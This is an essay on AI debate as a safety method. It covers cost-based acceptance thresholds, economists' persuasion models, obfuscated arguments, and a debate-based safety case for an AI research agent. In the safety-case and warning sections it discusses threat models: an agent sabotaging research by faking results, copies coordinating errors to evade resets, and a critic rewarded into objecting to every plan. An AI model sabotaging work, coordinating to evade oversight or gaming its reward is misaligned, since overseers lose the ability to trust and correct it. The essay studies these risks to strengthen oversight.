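The same costs determine how high to set the bar for D, the chance that the search would find a fatal flaw. Suppose the claim is true exactly when its argument is sound, and sound arguments always pass the search. A flawed argument passes with probability 1 − D, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − D). The judge should accept if the new odds are above A/R, which means that

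D > 1 − (R/A) × (odds before the search)

| Belief before the search | A = R | A = 9R | A = 99R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | any search | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 90% | any search | any search | 90.9% |

A bar of 95 per cent suits a judge who starts at even odds and thinks a false acceptance is 20 times as bad as a false rejection. It is too strict if the claim was already likely or a mistake is easy to undo, and too lax if the claim was unlikely and a lot is at stake.

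In the invented example, the judge had 1,000 claims, and 700 of them had no checkable argument. Of those 700, 200 were true. Accepting all 700 would prevent 200 false rejections but add 500 false acceptances. That is better than rejecting them all only if a false acceptance is less than 0.4 times as bad as a false rejection. If there had been 200 such claims and 180 were true, accepting them all would be better as long as a false acceptance was less than nine times as bad as a false rejection.

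But the share of true claims depends on the judge's rule. If a judge starts accepting uncheckable arguments because most of them are sound, dishonest debaters have a reason to make more of them. So the judge has to consider how debaters will respond when choosing a rule. Economists have studied this problem with simpler speakers and listeners.

### Checking one witness out of two

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a suspect arrested on the word of two witnesses. The suspect's lawyer says that the witnesses contradict each other. The court wants to release the suspect only if they do, but it has time to investigate just one witness.

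Suppose each witness could give any of ten accounts, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The accounts then differ in 90 cases. Hearing one witness's account doesn't help the court judge whether the other's is different. But the court can ask the lawyer to state both accounts, pick a witness at random, and release the suspect if that witness's account matches what the lawyer said. If the accounts are really the same, the lawyer has to misreport at least one, and the court will catch this at least half the time. With this rule, the court makes five mistakes on average in the 100 cases. The best rule without a random choice makes nine, and never releasing anyone makes 90.

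Here D is only 50 per cent, so a judge who requires 95 per cent would ignore the check. Suppose a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful detention. Then releasing everyone and releasing no one each cause 90 units of harm, while using the check causes 45.

Now suppose the lawyer claims that the two accounts are the same, which is true in only ten of the 100 cases. The same check would let through 45 of the 90 false claims. A judge who rejects every claim makes ten mistakes, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer. D is the same as before, but rejecting every claim is now the best policy because so few of the claims are true.

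They also give an upper limit on the chance of error for all problems with two things to check, counting both kinds of mistake equally. If a share δ of claims is true, rejecting everything is wrong with probability δ, and the random check is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. For any δ, at least one of these is a third or less.

### Choosing which evidence counts

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), Glazer and Rubinstein let the speaker choose which facts to show. Five facts bear on a claim, each equally likely to support it or not, so there are 32 equally likely cases. The claim is true if at least three facts support it, which happens in 16 cases. The speaker knows all five facts but can show at most two of the supporting ones.

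A sceptical listener might reject every claim because speakers with false claims often have two supporting facts as well. This listener is wrong in all 16 true cases. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in the ten cases with exactly two.

Under a better rule, the listener divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts the claim only if the speaker shows two facts from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts always has two in the same group, so the listener never rejects a true claim. Of the ten cases with exactly two supporting facts, only four have both in one group, so the listener makes four mistakes.

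No rule makes fewer than four mistakes. Suppose that exactly facts 1, 2 and 3 support the claim. Whatever this speaker shows, someone with only two of those facts could show it too. The listener must therefore reject this true claim or accept at least one of three false ones. The same holds for all ten cases with exactly three supporting facts. A mistake about a two-fact case accounts for at most three of these ten, and a mistake about a three-fact case accounts for only one, so three mistakes account for at most nine.

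The speaker has to know the listener's rule. A speaker whose claim rests on facts 1, 2 and 4 needs to show 1 and 2, but without knowing the rule might show 1 and 4 and lose. If speakers picked two supporting facts at random, the listener would make 13.6 mistakes on average instead of four, which is hardly better than rejecting everything.

The listener also has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the speaker. Everyone with a true claim can show an accepted pair, so a speaker who shows 1 and 4 presumably had no accepted pair to show. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener has no reason to abandon the best rule in any problem of this kind with finitely many cases.

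### When rejecting everything is right

The four-mistake rule is best if false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad. But all its mistakes are false acceptances, so its penalty becomes high when those count for more. The table compares it with stricter and looser rules. Penalties are totals over the 32 cases, with each false rejection counting as 1.

| Accept the claim if the speaker shows | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost if A = R | A = 3R | A = 6R | A = 9R |
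|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two facts | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Two from {1, 2, 3}, or 4 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 1 and 2 only | 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing (reject everything) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

As false acceptances become worse relative to false rejections, the best rule accepts fewer pairs. Once a false acceptance is more than seven times as bad as a false rejection, the listener should reject everything. For example, eight of the 32 cases include both facts 1 and 2, and the claim is true in seven of those eight. Seeing that pair can therefore make the listener at most 87.5 per cent sure, but the listener would need to be 90 per cent sure to accept the claim if a false acceptance were nine times as bad.

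An announced rule beats blanket scepticism only if the speaker can show strong enough evidence for the stakes. If the speaker could show three facts, the listener would make no mistakes, whatever the stakes.

### How much of this carries over to debate

If a debate judge is consistent, debaters in training learn from their rewards which arguments it accepts, so the judge doesn't need to publish a rule. An honest debater with several arguments for a claim can then learn to use the one the judge will accept.

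Debate also adds an opponent, which can make the same amount of evidence go further. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, found that the best way to read a counterargument depends on the argument it answers. Suppose that in the five-fact problem each side may show one fact, and that the listener accepts only these answers:

| Speaker shows that this fact supports the claim | Opponent must show that one of these does not |
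|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The speaker wins if the opponent has no accepted answer. The listener now makes three mistakes. He wrongly accepts the claim when only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4 support it, and wrongly rejects it when the supporting facts are 1, 3 and 5. If he heard only the speaker, and believed the claim only when the speaker cited facts 1 and 2 or facts 3 and 4, he would make the same two false acceptances but four false rejections. Under these rules, adding an opponent therefore prevents three false rejections without causing any more false acceptances.

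The grouping rule works because a true claim in the five-fact problem needs only three of the five facts, so its speaker always has an accepted pair to show. No rule can do the same for a long argument that fails if one step is wrong. If the wrong step could be any of 1,000, the judge can announce in advance which 20 to show, but no set of 20 is more informative than another.

The models also assume that the speaker knows every relevant fact and can't fake the evidence. But with an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows which step is wrong, and the opponent may have no evidence to show the judge.

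### Usefulness or safety?

In the five-fact problem, every mistake does harm, including rejecting a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a milder kind of harm when their prover-estimator protocol rejects true claims. They say they need stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole, "only for usefulness, not safety".

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They focus on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection,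 replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

The company would have to support four claims:

1. Debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because training by debate continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

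For the fourth claim, the company estimates how many bad actions effective sabotage would take, and how many the agent is likely to get away with. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and sabotage needs ten bad ones. If each action has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions is about one in nine million. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of ten or more is 54 per cent. This calculation understates the danger if the agent coordinates its errors. Buhl and colleagues rely on the resets to make coordination harder, but warn that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

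For the second claim, the company has to show that the ideal debate procedure is stable, meaning that small disturbances would not change its answers. Stability matters because the ideal procedure would include every argument and counterargument, which would make it impossibly long, so training can only approximate it. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support the claim of stability and left the space for evidence blank in their diagram.

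They argue that the gap need not make the system unsafe. If a question has no stable argument, they say, the protocol gives no answer, so it is "safe for all queries but useful only for stable queries". They admit that the protocol would not be very useful if many relevant questions were unstable. That could happen in AI research, where they think research taste and plans may be hard to defend step by step.

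The published protocol supports a weaker conclusion. Alice has to say whether the main claim is true or false, so a designer would need to add an option to give no answer. Low average rewards can show that training has failed, but not which questions Alice gets wrong. The soundness theorem also limits only her average reward, so it doesn't guarantee safety on every question.

Even a protocol that reliably gave no answer would be safe only if the lack of an answer did no harm. The sketch meets this condition for the agent's papers. The company trains a checker, runs several debates about each paper, and uses the paper only if it is judged true in every debate. If a sound paper fails because its argument is too delicate, the company loses a useful result but doesn't act on a false one.

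### When the rejected truth is a warning

The distinction no longer holds if a company carries out plans unless someone shows they are dangerous. If the judge then ignores a true warning because its argument is long and fragile, people come to harm even though the judge accepted no false argument.

Barnes and Christiano regard this kind of knowledge as central to safety because they are concerned with systems that cause harm deliberately rather than through incompetence. Such a system knows what a dangerous action will lead to and knows that its supervisors would object. If the supervisors knew everything the system knew, they would foresee the harm too and could train the system not to plan or act that way. A method that leaves out whatever the system can't prove may therefore leave out the knowledge supervisors need to prevent the harm.

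They think no small or robust argument can justify many important decisions, and they see two ways to supervise a system on those decisions. Researchers could find a class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably locate, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue each case, but neither was available in 2020. They also didn't count these decisions, so how much safety the rule gives up is a matter of judgement.

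Both sides can be right about different decisions. The cost threshold shows why. Suppose a dangerous plan does 20 times as much damage as stopping a safe one. The company should then go ahead only if it is more than 95.2 per cent sure that the plan is safe. Equivalently, it should stop if the chance of danger is above

1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8 per cent

How much confidence a judge should demand depends on what people will do after the verdict, so the judge can't set the bar from the wording of the claim alone. Demanding 95 per cent confidence in "the plan is safe" is careful, but demanding it in "the plan is dangerous" is reckless, because people might then go ahead with a plan that is probably dangerous.

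### Abstaining

Declining to give a verdict is safest when waiting does little harm, as with most mathematical theorems. When someone has to act before there is a verdict, the default they fall back on may favour the wrong side.

A judge may also find it hard to keep abstaining. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a listener will want to stick to the best rule when there are only two possible responses, but with three this result can fail. Their counterexample works like the sale of a used car. Suppose 40 per cent of cars are sound and 60 per cent are faulty. Sellers of faulty cars have a report of the fault, which they can show or hide. Sellers of sound cars have no report. A buyer can pay full price, pay a reduced price or walk away. The buyer gains 1 for paying the right price, loses 1 for paying the wrong one and gets 0 for walking away.

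The buyer's best policy to announce is to pay the reduced price to anyone who shows a report and buy from no one else. Sellers of faulty cars then show their reports, because a reduced price is better than no sale, and the buyer gains 0.6 on average. But now every seller who shows no report has a sound car, so the buyer is tempted to pay them full price. Once sellers expect this, those with faulty cars hide their reports. If the buyer kept paying full price to everyone who showed no report, the buyer would lose 0.2 on average.

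Developers of a debate judge could face the same temptation. If the judge's abstentions discourage dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments, most of the remaining uncheckable arguments may be honest. Developers may then want the judge to start accepting them, which would give dishonest debaters a reason to use obfuscated arguments again.

### Paying for more checking

Instead of abstaining, the judge could pass the question to experts or order a longer search. This extra checking is worth most for claims close to the threshold for acceptance. Suppose accepting a false claim does 9 units of harm and rejecting a true one does 1, which puts the threshold at 90 per cent. If a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, the expected harm is 0.8 from rejecting it and 1.8 from accepting it, so a check that settled the question would be worth up to 0.8. At 90 per cent the check would be worth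 up to 0.9, but at 99 per cent, where the judge would accept anyway, it would be worth no more than 0.09.

Repeating an imperfect check also means rejecting more true claims. Suppose that in each debate about a research paper, the judge has a 20 per cent chance of approving a false paper and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a sound one. If the company requires approval in five independent debates, the chance of approving a false paper falls to 0.03 per cent, but the chance of refusing a sound one rises to 23 per cent.

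If all five debates miss the same flaw, the company loses those sound papers without catching the false one. This is likely when the argument is obfuscated, because a search with almost no chance of finding the flaw still has almost no chance after five tries. A longer search can settle an argument with a thousand steps, but not one with a trillion.

### Acting on a warning that nobody can prove

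People often take precautions against dangers they consider unlikely. A judge could likewise treat an unproven warning as a reason for caution without accepting it as true. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the system warns about safe plans.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and that stopping a safe plan does 1 unit of harm and carrying out a dangerous one does 20. A system flags 18 of the dangerous plans and about 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 15.5 per cent of the flagged plans are dangerous, but that is well above 4.8 per cent, the threshold above which stopping a plan does less expected harm than carrying it out. Stopping every flagged plan leads to about 138 units of harm, 98 from stopping safe plans and 40 from the two dangerous plans the system missed. Ignoring the flags leads to 400.

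If the same system warned about more than roughly 37 per cent of the safe plans, the company would lose less by ignoring it. A critic rewarded for objecting could easily reach that rate. In the Kenton experiments, the critic nearly always objected by the end of training. If a critic warns about every plan, its warnings carry no information. Its developers could penalise false warnings, but once the company stops a plan, it may never find out whether the warning was right.

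Small trials can solve part of this problem. Suppose the company tests each plan that has a warning on a small scale, at a cost of 0.1 per plan, and the trial reveals any danger before it does serious damage. Trials for the 116 plans with warnings would cost about 12. Adding the 40 for the two missed plans brings the total to about 52, down from 138. The company also learns which warnings were right, so it can reward the system for accuracy. Trials work for a bridge design or a new drug if the problem shows up early, but they would not work for a plan that looks harmless in a trial and becomes dangerous only once an AI system has enough power to carry it out.
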